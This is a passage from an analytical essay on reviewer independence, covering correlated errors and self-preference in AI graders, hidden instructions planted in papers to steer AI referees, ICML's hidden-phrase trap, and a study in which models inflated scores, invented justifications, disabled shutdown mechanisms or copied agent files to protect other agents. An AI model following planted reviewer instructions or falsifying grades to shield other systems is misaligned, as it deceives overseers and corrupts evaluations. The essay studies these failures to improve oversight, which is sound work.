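| Error correlation | Effective reviewers, out of three | Passes if any reviewer can block | Passes if two approvals suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4% | 35.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 13.1% | 36.2% |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 25.2% | 37.9% |
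| 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |

At a correlation of 0.56, a bad item passes about 25% of the time under the blocking rule, compared with 16% when an adversary holds one of three independent seats. An adversary who discovers the shared blind spot can also use it repeatedly without corrupting a reviewer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports this correlation of 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies. Each model chose the better answer in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Only the correlation applies to the example, because graders this accurate would let through far fewer bad items than the table shows. The correlation may also differ on other tasks.

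Adding more models as reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on questions that 100 people had also answered. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At their average correlation of 0.39, adding any number of similar models could not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Human panels drawn from the same data were equivalent to about four to six independent graders, roughly twice as many as the models.

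Difficulty probably isn't the main reason the models fail on the same questions. Kohli controlled for it by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved. Finer groupings explained more, but still less than half. This evidence is fairly good, though the questions that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people.

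Better models also tend to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did accurate models from different companies.

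When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

A more varied panel does not always reach better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, which doubled the panel's effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The enlarged panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

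### Whether models overrate their own answers

A model shows self-preference when it rates its own output, or a related model's, more highly than the output deserves. A high rating alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the output may really be better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, designed their study around this objection. They took 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians and had eight models answer each one, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer highly only because the answer was good, the others should have ranked it highly too.

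All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but much of that preference was justified, since the other models ranked its answer second on average. Its bias of 0.97 places was still nearly the maximum for its position, because an answer in second place can rise by only one.

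The eight models can't all be right about their own answers, because the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, and the published win rates imply that the models ranked their own answers about 3.4 on average. A model could still be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong. It is not known which models were most mistaken, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete.

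Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a stronger objection. A model that gets a question wrong is often a poor grader of that question, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. They reproduced four earlier studies and replaced the grader's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answer to a right one 35.3% of the time. It preferred another model's wrong answer 28.8% of the time, so only 6.5 percentage points came from the answer being its own.

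Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across the studies to this kind of uncertainty, and half of the results lost statistical significance. They mostly tested older models than Ansari and colleagues. They also varied the answer while keeping the grader fixed, whereas Ansari and colleagues varied the grader for the same answer. Both results could be correct if a model tends to favor answers that reflect its own mistaken beliefs, whoever wrote them.

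Kim and colleagues found direct evidence of this mechanism. When they graded other models against one model's answers, a wrong answer counted as correct whenever that model had made the same mistake. Models from the same company as the grading model often benefited most. Self-preference may therefore arise largely because a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing it. In Ansari and colleagues' study, telling the graders who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15, which is consistent with this explanation.

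AI reviewers can be more lenient toward their own work even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to find out. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have said it would pass if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake about other models' code. GPT-5 also probably misses some of its own bugs when reviewing for the same reason it made them when writing.

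On a medical benchmark without objectively correct verdicts, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of models did. A gap that large could change the ranking of the leading models, whether it comes from bias or confusion.

### Hidden instructions to AI referees

In mid-2025, people discovered that some preprints contained hidden instructions to AI referees, for example in white text on a white page. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers on arXiv. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, five contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and three contained a detailed outline of strengths to praise.

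It is less clear how well these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which a real example had no clear effect, because the chatbot's review was already favorable without it. Controlled studies have since shown that hidden instructions can raise ratings and reduce the number of weaknesses an AI review mentions. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), models differ widely in how well they resist such instructions.

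Hidden instructions in a paper direct the reviewer more than they deceive it. A model that follows an instruction to write only praise might still recommend acceptance even if it could correctly identify a fault when asked. The instruction changes the model's verdict without changing its assessment of the paper. The author is then dictating the review, as when a referee signs a report the author drafted.

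Rewording an abstract to make a weak paper sound stronger is ordinary deception, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that this can also raise AI reviewers' scores. The outlines of strengths fall between deception and instruction, since they may persuade the model as well as instruct it.

An author who hides instructions in a paper has much less control than a corrupt editor. The instructions affect only the review of that paper, and they work only if a referee uses an AI model that follows them. But the author needs no accomplice, and a referee who submits the model's review without reading the paper may never know that the author decided the verdict.

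### AI-written reviews at conferences

Authors could benefit more often when more referees rely on AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that the share of ICLR reviews its detector classed as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the detection company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI.

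Another detector gives a much lower figure. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own method with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

| Detector | Fully AI-written | Refined with AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true figures for these reviews. Both detectors' results suggest that AI had some part in more than half of them, but the results differ on how often it replaced the referee's own writing. The difference matters because AI-written reviews of the same paper may share blind spots. If AI-written reviews are spread at random, a paper with three reviews has about an 11% chance of getting at least two of them when 21% of all reviews are AI-written, but less than a 1% chance when 5% are.

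ICML had firmer evidence because it set a trap. For its 2026 conference, it gave each reviewer one of two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML's *LLM Policy* says the organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy at random so they could compare the results. Reviewers who strongly preferred to use AI did not have to follow the ban.

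*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisers enforced their policy on LLM use in reviews. They hid an instruction in each paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A person checked every review that contained them. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

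The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review because they had submitted papers themselves. The 1% is a minimum, because reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the chatbot's text or deleting the instruction, and the method had become public early in the review period.

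The trap is also evidence that current models are vulnerable to authors' hidden instructions. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed ICML's hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. Those instructions were only to include two harmless phrases, though, and models may refuse more often when told to praise a bad paper.

NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential, but lets them use AI for background research. This year it also hid instructions in papers. The Transmitter reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had hidden the instructions. At ICLR, reviewers who post very poor reviews with false claims or invented references may lose their own submissions, whether or not AI wrote the reviews. ICLR can enforce this rule without proving who wrote a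 review, but the rule wouldn't catch a competent AI review that has the same blind spots as two other reviews.

### A company that controls its own grader

A company that trains, instructs and selects the model that grades its product has far more control over the review than an author who hides a sentence in a paper. This is often harmless, because a company looking for faults in its own product is both the reviewed party and the principal, and a lenient grader would only mislead its engineers. A conflict of interest arises when the company presents the grades to customers, regulators or the public as evidence that the product is safe.

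A single sentence in a grader's instructions can change its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether the same 1,520 answers were safe, with and without an added sentence saying what the scores would lead to. A version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of borderline answers to one set of harmful requests as unsafe under ordinary instructions, but 23.3% when the instructions said that high scores would get the graded model deployed to millions of users.

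That is about 15 answers in 150. The researchers did not test an irrelevant extra sentence, which might also have changed some verdicts, but most of the other changes they measured also made the verdicts more lenient. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the influence. An outsider who could see the grader's instructions would have spotted the sentence.

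The company can also choose a favourable grader or measure without changing any instructions. Ansari and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than other models did, on a five-point scale. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other models did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A company that graded its product with Terra could make the product look better by publishing only the rankings.

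A company can inflate its product's score by choosing among graders, even if every grader is honest. Suppose it tries ten graders whose scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average.

Control over training is harder for an outsider to check, because the leniency is in the model rather than in text anyone can read. A company could train a grader on examples that treat a certain fault as acceptable. It could also do this by accident if it uses a flawed grader to choose the next grader's training examples. Pombal and colleagues warn that a model that helps train itself may learn to satisfy its own preferences instead of getting better at the task.

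These experiments show that a company could easily rig a grader to mislead the public and might leave little trace, though none of them shows a company doing so. Human reviewers can complain about pressure, as some did in the Boeing case, but if a company replaces a strict AI grader with a lenient one, only its own staff may know.

### Whether models protect one another

In the experiments on self-preference, the graders had no reason to think their verdicts would harm another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested models that did have a reason to think so. The researchers put eight leading models in scenarios at a fictional company, where each had to assess another AI agent or manage the files that agent ran on. If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down. Nobody told the model to prevent the shutdown, but it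 could read about its past interactions with the agent.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another agent. Some raised the agent's scores above the shutdown threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct. Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent's files to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. An open refusal also obstructs the review, but unlike an inflated score, it lets the principal know that something is wrong.

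The most striking figures are a poor guide to how AI models grade other models' work. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly agent in 99.7% of trials, but preventing an agent's shutdown is different from giving it a false score.

The scenarios were also highly artificial. In one, described in the replication *Peer preservation in LLMs*, the model scored 20 answers that researchers had designed to fail. It could also find its colleague's trustworthiness rating, such as 9.5 out of 10. Few real graders learn that they have a friendly history with the system they are grading and that a low score will get that system shut down. A model might treat such a setting as a story and play the part it thinks is expected.

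The replication confirmed that five of the models protected other agents, usually more so when relations had been good. However, its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, the human received about as much protection as the AI.

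That result counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. Safety training may instead have taught them to avoid harming others in general. Potter's team suggests this explanation, along with role-playing, patterns in the training data and a real motive to preserve other models. The principal gets a false score under any of these explanations.

Gupta and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that graders are trying to protect the graded model. In one version, they told graders that low scores would permanently shut that model down. On borderline answers, this threat did not have the largest effect on any of the three graders. The promise of deployment made two of them, including DeepSeek-R1, more lenient than the threat of shutdown did.

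Models can also help each other without being loyal to each other. Cahyono's agents learned to accept each other's unverified work because they were rewarded for it. In AISI's exercise, the agents that left messages for others were all working on the same task. There is fairly good evidence that models will sometimes falsify a grade to spare another agent, but it comes from invented settings, and nobody has shown how often this happens in ordinary grading.

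### What AI reviewers do better

AI reviewers have an advantage over people because researchers can repeat an AI's review under controlled conditions. Gupta and colleagues could give a grader the same answers four times and change one sentence, because the grader remembered nothing between runs. A human referee shown the same paper four times would remember it and probably guess the experiment's purpose.

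AI reviewers are also much easier to test on known cases than human reviewers are. If a company gives an AI grader 200 items with planted faults and it catches 60% of them, its true catch rate on similar items is probably within about 7 percentage points of 60%. Auer had eight papers to review for NeurIPS. At eight papers a year, testing a human referee on 200 papers would take 25 years, even if every paper contained a planted fault.

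Many AI reviewers can judge the same cases, so researchers can also measure their shared errors directly. Kohli's estimate of the panel's effective size stabilized after about 200 questions. Journals rarely have comparable data on human reviewers, because most papers get only a few reviews and nobody knows the correct verdict.

These tests cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and a grader may behave differently on others. Repeating a review also requires the same model. Potter's team told the replicators that they had rerun Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup and got different results from their published ones. The replicators suspect that Google had changed the model without changing its name. Unless Google keeps the old version available to outsiders, they cannot repeat the original review.

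## What makes a reviewer independent, and which safeguards have been tested

A company can test its AI grader on hundreds of planted faults, but outsiders learn little from the result if the company also chose the faults. With any reviewer, human or AI, it helps to ask what power the reviewed party has over the review. Six questions cover most of it:

- Who appoints the reviewer? Boeing selected the employees who represented the FAA.
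- Who pays? An auditor may fear losing a client's fees even if the client never mentions them.
- Who assigns the cases? A corrupt editor can send a paper to reviewers who will approve it.
- Who controls the evidence? A company may tidy its records or decide which model an outsider can test.
- Who can suppress the report? An honest verdict does the public little good if the reviewed party can keep it private.
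- Who can dismiss the reviewer? This includes declining to renew a contract.

A reviewer is independent if the answer to these questions is never the reviewed party or someone acting for it. The questions cover only the reviewed party's built-in power over the reviewer, so an independent reviewer may still be careless or take a bribe.

A reviewer can be independent in most respects and still be compromised by one weakness. KPMG did not appoint the PCAOB's inspectors, pay them or choose which audits they examined, and it could not block their findings or fire them. But the leaked inspection lists let KPMG revise the paperwork that inspectors relied on. If the board had held a copy of each audit file from the day KPMG signed the audit, inspectors could have seen the changes. Similarly, assessors inside AI companies may refuse payment but still need the company's permission to publish their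 evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on reviewer independence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

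Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. In practice, the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a token review. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably never took all the measurements they reported.

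The researchers and the regulator studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which ran in 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- Assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
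- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent back-checkers to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulate pollution, while the back-checkers found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. If the plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too, so this is strong evidence that auditors were making up numbers.

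Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system lowered that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise the estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

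The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator often threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but seldom did so when the excess was small. Accurate reports therefore led to cleaner plants mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

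#### Which changes deserve the credit

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay began a year later, and the pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the same time, which suggests that it had its own effect. But every plant under the new system got this change at once, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the whole package.

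Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. A regulator that adopts only random assignment therefore can't expect the same 80% reduction in false reports.

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, according to J-PAL. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the evaluation, says the scheme also includes a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but its summary does not mention paying auditors for accuracy.

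More frequent inspections did less good. According to a grant summary on Grantome, they improved compliance only modestly in the same research project, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up.

#### India's national rules of 2025

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a national system of registered auditors. The table compares this system with the two Gujarat systems.

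| | Gujarat's old system | The experiment | National rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Regulator certifies auditors | Regulator certifies auditors | An agency chosen by the government certifies auditors |
| Payment | Plant | Central pool | Left to government guidelines |
| Assignment | Plant | Random | Random, but the rules also mention audits assigned by companies |
| Evidence | Plant knows the date of the visit | The same, plus unannounced back-checks | Auditors may enter and take samples when the government assigns the audit |
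| Suppression | Plant may fail to file a report | Plant may fail to file a report | Auditors must keep project information confidential |
| Dismissal | Plant can hire someone else | Plant cannot replace its auditor | Government can bar an auditor after a hearing |

Even in the experiment, a plant could hide a bad result by not filing an audit. About three in ten plants filed none in a given year, despite the risk of closure, though some of these had shut down or said the rule did not apply to them.

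The national rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit, but do not settle who pays for the audit itself. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors themselves, which could bring back Gujarat's original problem. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

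If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This may be a useful safeguard when a private factory has bought a lenient audit. But when the government owns the plant, it is the party under review and can overrule the auditor, even one it neither chose nor paid.

### The objection that every checker needs a checker

Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might weaken over time if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors. The Roman poet Juvenal made the same objection to guards in general, and Hurwicz (2007) took his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, from it. Hurwicz called the problem an "infinite regress of guardians". As an argument, it runs:

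1. A reviewer who can profit from a false verdict will give one unless someone checks the reviewer.
2. Whoever does the checking can also profit from a false verdict, and so needs a checker too.
3. The number of checkers is finite, so nobody checks the last one.
4. The last checker will therefore be corrupt, which leaves the previous one with nothing to fear, and so on back to the first reviewer.

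The fourth step assumes that every unchecked person is corrupt. In practice some people are honest without supervision, and a check can deter lying even if it often fails. Write G for what a reviewer gains from a false report, P for the penalty if someone exposes it, and r for the share of cases that back-checkers re-inspect. If back-checkers always expose a false report, lying doesn't pay when

r × P > G.

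With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the principal must re-inspect more than 10% of cases. Suppose half the back-checkers are also corrupt and hide what they find. Re-inspection then exposes a false report only half the time, so the condition becomes

r × 0.5 × 100 > 10,

and the principal must re-inspect more than 20%. If 80% of the back-checkers are corrupt, the figure is 50%. At 90%, even re-inspecting every case is not enough.

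This answer to the regress requires that some back-checkers be honest and that the reviewer be unable to tell whether an honest one will come. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, examines what happens if nobody is honest. In his model, each checker cares only about money, neighbouring checkers can make secret deals, and an investigation sometimes misses real wrongdoing.

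A guilty person would bribe a checker with any amount up to the fine they face, so the principal must offer the checker at least that much to report them. But a large reward also tempts the checker to accuse people without investigating. The principal therefore needs a heavy fine for unfounded accusations and a second checker to detect them. The first checker could bribe the second to overlook an unfounded accusation, so the second needs a still larger reward. The rewards have to grow without limit as more checkers are added, which no real budget allows.

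Strulovici also doubts a solution he attributes to Hurwicz, in which three people form a circle and each checks the next. Each would have some indirect control over their own checker, which would encourage all three to collude. Hurwicz himself relied more on people whose ethics rule out corruption, who he thought were rare but did exist.

Some field evidence supports this mixed view of people. In an experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002), summarised by Innovation Growth Lab, an employer reduced its monitoring of staff who made telephone calls. Some employees cheated much more, but many did not take advantage, and those who did tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. A principal can therefore expect some honesty from unsupervised reviewers, but may lose it by treating them badly.

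### Planted test cases

Back-checkers have to work out the right answer for each case themselves. A planted test case takes less work to mark because the principal already knows what is wrong with it. For example, airport X-ray systems can insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives a theoretical case for holding monitors responsible for whether they really monitor. As Duflo and colleagues describe the proposal, the principal makes random changes and checks whether the monitor reports them. Duflo and colleagues did not need to make such changes in Gujarat, because pollution varied enough on its own for back-checks to serve the same purpose.

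ICML's hidden instructions were also planted tests, but they tested whether referees had broken a promise not to use AI, not whether referees could find a fault in a paper.

Planted cases work better against carelessness than against bribery. A reviewer who sells verdicts knows who has paid and has no reason to approve a planted paper from a stranger, so he can pass every test and still approve every customer's work. Catching him requires either rechecking verdicts he has given on real cases or having an investigator pose as a customer.

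An adversary can also take over the test of a reviewer. Anyone who knows which cases are planted can tell the reviewer. Strulovici notes that Rahman's scheme is vulnerable to a deal between the principal and the person under review. An AI company that tests its own grader can choose faults that the grader already catches, so someone outside the company should choose the planted cases. Those cases should also look like ordinary ones, because an AI grader may recognise a test and behave differently in ordinary work.

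### Published reviews

If a journal publishes its reviews, outsiders can look for copied wording, empty praise or faults that every reviewer missed. Publishing the handling editor's name also helps, as it did in Richardson and colleagues' search of PLOS ONE. This is evidence that openness helps outsiders detect problems, but not that it prevents them.

Publishing reviewers' names is more dangerous than publishing their reviews, because it exposes reviewers to bribes and threats like those reported after the OpenReview leak. A journal can avoid most of this risk by publishing the reviews and keeping the names in confidential records for investigators.

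A published review may still be fake, and readers may trust the paper more because the review is public. Published reviews therefore need a check of the reviewer's identity.

### Outside critics

Critics with no post at a journal have found many problems that its reviewers missed. René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist in the Netherlands, examined about 900 articles published in *Bioengineered* between 2010 and 2023. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, he found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter of them. The reviewed party does not appoint, pay or assign such critics, and it usually can't dismiss them.

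Critics can't make a journal act, though. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers* (2026) reports that two critics formally asked Elsevier to retract two papers by the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. More than a year later, the publisher said it would begin investigating soon. Nearly a decade earlier, two institutions had found Macchiarini guilty of misconduct in related work.

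The *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* has retracted only 12 of the 352 articles that Fabian Wittmers reported, or about 3.4%, according to Retraction Watch. This figure doesn't measure his accuracy, because some of his other reports may be mistaken and the journal may be slow.

An adversary can try to discredit critics or pose as a critic. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (2026), by Bik, who investigates suspect scientific papers, describes an author called Edward Mason who had apparently published nothing on research integrity before 2026. By December 2 his ResearchGate profile listed 143 items from that year, 107 of them from July to October. Most were about PubPeer, Retraction Watch and the people who investigate papers, including Bik, and many questioned their expertise, independence or finances. By November 23 the preprint server SSRN had marked all 36 of his preprints there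 as withdrawn.

Bik is one of Mason's targets. Nothing public shows that anyone with papers under investigation is behind Mason, and people who accuse others of misconduct should expect scrutiny themselves. Still, the case shows that one account can publish criticism much faster than its targets can answer it. Journals can limit the damage by checking the evidence in each complaint, regardless of who sent it or how many accounts repeat it. That would also have been a good way to handle the false supporters in the XZ and AISI cases.

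### Protected whistleblowers

Insiders can report deals that outsiders cannot see, as the partner who exposed KPMG's leaked lists did. In scientific publishing, Social Science Space describes emails from a purported whistleblower about an alleged network of authors and editors who produced and sold dubious papers. Nick Wise, a researcher who investigated the claims, linked people associated with the scheme to at least 60 journal issues that were still online. Editors and publishers gave accounts that supported the claims, but the claims remain allegations.

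Keeping a whistleblower's name secret may not be enough to protect them, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) explain in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. If investigators come only when someone complains, the wrongdoer knows from their arrival that someone has complained, and can easily guess who if few people could have known about the misconduct.

Random inspections protect people who complain, because a visit no longer proves that someone complained. Suppose one site in ten has a complaint, and investigators visit 70% of the sites with complaints and 20% of the others. Out of 100 sites, they visit 7 with complaints and 18 without, so only 28% of the visited sites have a complaint. In exchange for this protection, investigators ignore three complaints in ten and make most of their visits to sites where nobody complained. Back-checks can protect people in the same way and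 also deter false reports.

The reviewed party can take over this safeguard as well, for instance by running the office that receives complaints. It can also file false complaints to try to get a strict reviewer removed. Complaints should go to someone outside the reviewed party's control, who should look for independent evidence before acting against anyone.

### Reopening past verdicts

When an adversary has held a reviewer's seat, the principal must reopen every verdict that came from it, because none of them is reliable. The adversary may have approved strangers' work to look normal, or rejected work to block competitors. An honest reviewer who missed one forgery, by contrast, may have judged everything else properly.

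This can mean going back many years. *Science of the Total Environment*, the journal that received reviews under stolen names, had retracted 165 papers in 2026 by September, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). The papers dated from 2018 to 2025, and most had suspicious changes in authorship or editors with conflicts of interest. Editors who had collaborated with the authors handled at least 50 of the papers, according to an excerpt in Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC*.

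Whoever re-reviews the papers should pass the six questions too. Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026) reports that *Ceramics International* retracted 56 papers, more than 50 of them at the request of someone the notices call an "impartial field expert". Bringing in such an expert is better than asking the original editors to judge their own decisions, but readers can't tell how independent the new verdicts are without knowing who chose and paid the expert.

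#### How reopening strengthens deterrence

The condition r × P > G assumes a penalty for each false report. If the principal imposes only one penalty no matter how many reports were false, a reviewer who lies often may still gain more than they lose.

In Gujarat, an audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. Suppose a team files 15 false reports, gains 10 from each, and faces a 20% chance of a back-check on each one. The chance that at least one back-check exposes it is

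1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

If the regulator then imposes a single fine of 100, the team gains 150 and expects to lose only about 96. If the regulator instead reopens all 15 reports and fines the team 100 for each, the expected loss is about 1,450. With full reopening, even a 1% back-check rate would deter this team, but it would not deter a team that planned only one false report.

#### How long *Bioengineered* has taken

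Investigating paper mills can be slow, as the case of the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* shows. In *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*, the publisher's publishing director, Todd Hummel, recalls that in early 2021 it noticed a sudden rise in submissions and many requests to change papers' listed authors. Both are signs of a paper mill, and the journal began investigating that year.

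Aquarius posted his analysis in March 2025. Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025) reports that the journal had retracted 86 papers between January 2022 and May 2025, about two a month. Web of Science, a major index of journals, had just removed it. In July, Taylor & Francis stopped accepting new submissions to the journal so that it could concentrate on the investigations, and announced that it had marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation.

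Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted another 119 papers in October 2026, more than in the first three years and four months of retractions combined. The investigation was still going on more than five years after the publisher first became concerned.

Nobody has publicly established that a corrupt editor or reviewer let these papers in, so *Bioengineered* is evidence about how long it takes to reopen accepted papers, not about how the mill got them accepted. Investigators have to examine images, ask authors for data and let them reply. Doing this for 1,000 articles would take even a determined publisher time.

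Meanwhile, people may rely on the papers. Clinical guidelines and policy documents have cited studies from a suspected paper mill, according to another analysis that Retraction Watch covered. The notices on *Bioengineered*'s articles are useful because they warn readers before the publisher reaches a decision. A journal that discovers a false reviewer could add such notices the same day to every paper that reviewer judged.

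#### Code approvals and model evaluations

A software project that discovers a false maintainer has one advantage over a journal, because its version history usually records who merged each change. The project can often return to the last release before the maintainer gained access, then review the later changes one by one. But returning to an old release also removes honest work and security fixes, and other programs may depend on the newer version.

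The project also has to review more than the merged changes. In the XZ case, investigators needed to compare the downloadable packages with the public source code. A thorough review would also cover the bug reports Jia Tan closed, in case any was a real warning, and anyone Jia Tan promoted or gave access.

Checking a sample of the changes would not be enough. If a maintainer approved 700 changes and one was malicious, a random sample of 100 would have only a 14% chance of including it. Sampling can show roughly how often a reviewer was wrong, but one missed backdoor may be enough to compromise every user.

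If the reviewer was an AI model that graded other models, the company would have to repeat every evaluation that relied on it, using a grader with different blind spots. The company would need the original questions and answers, the grader's instructions and a record of which decisions depended on the grades. If it had released a model because of those grades, it might have to restrict that model until the new results arrived.

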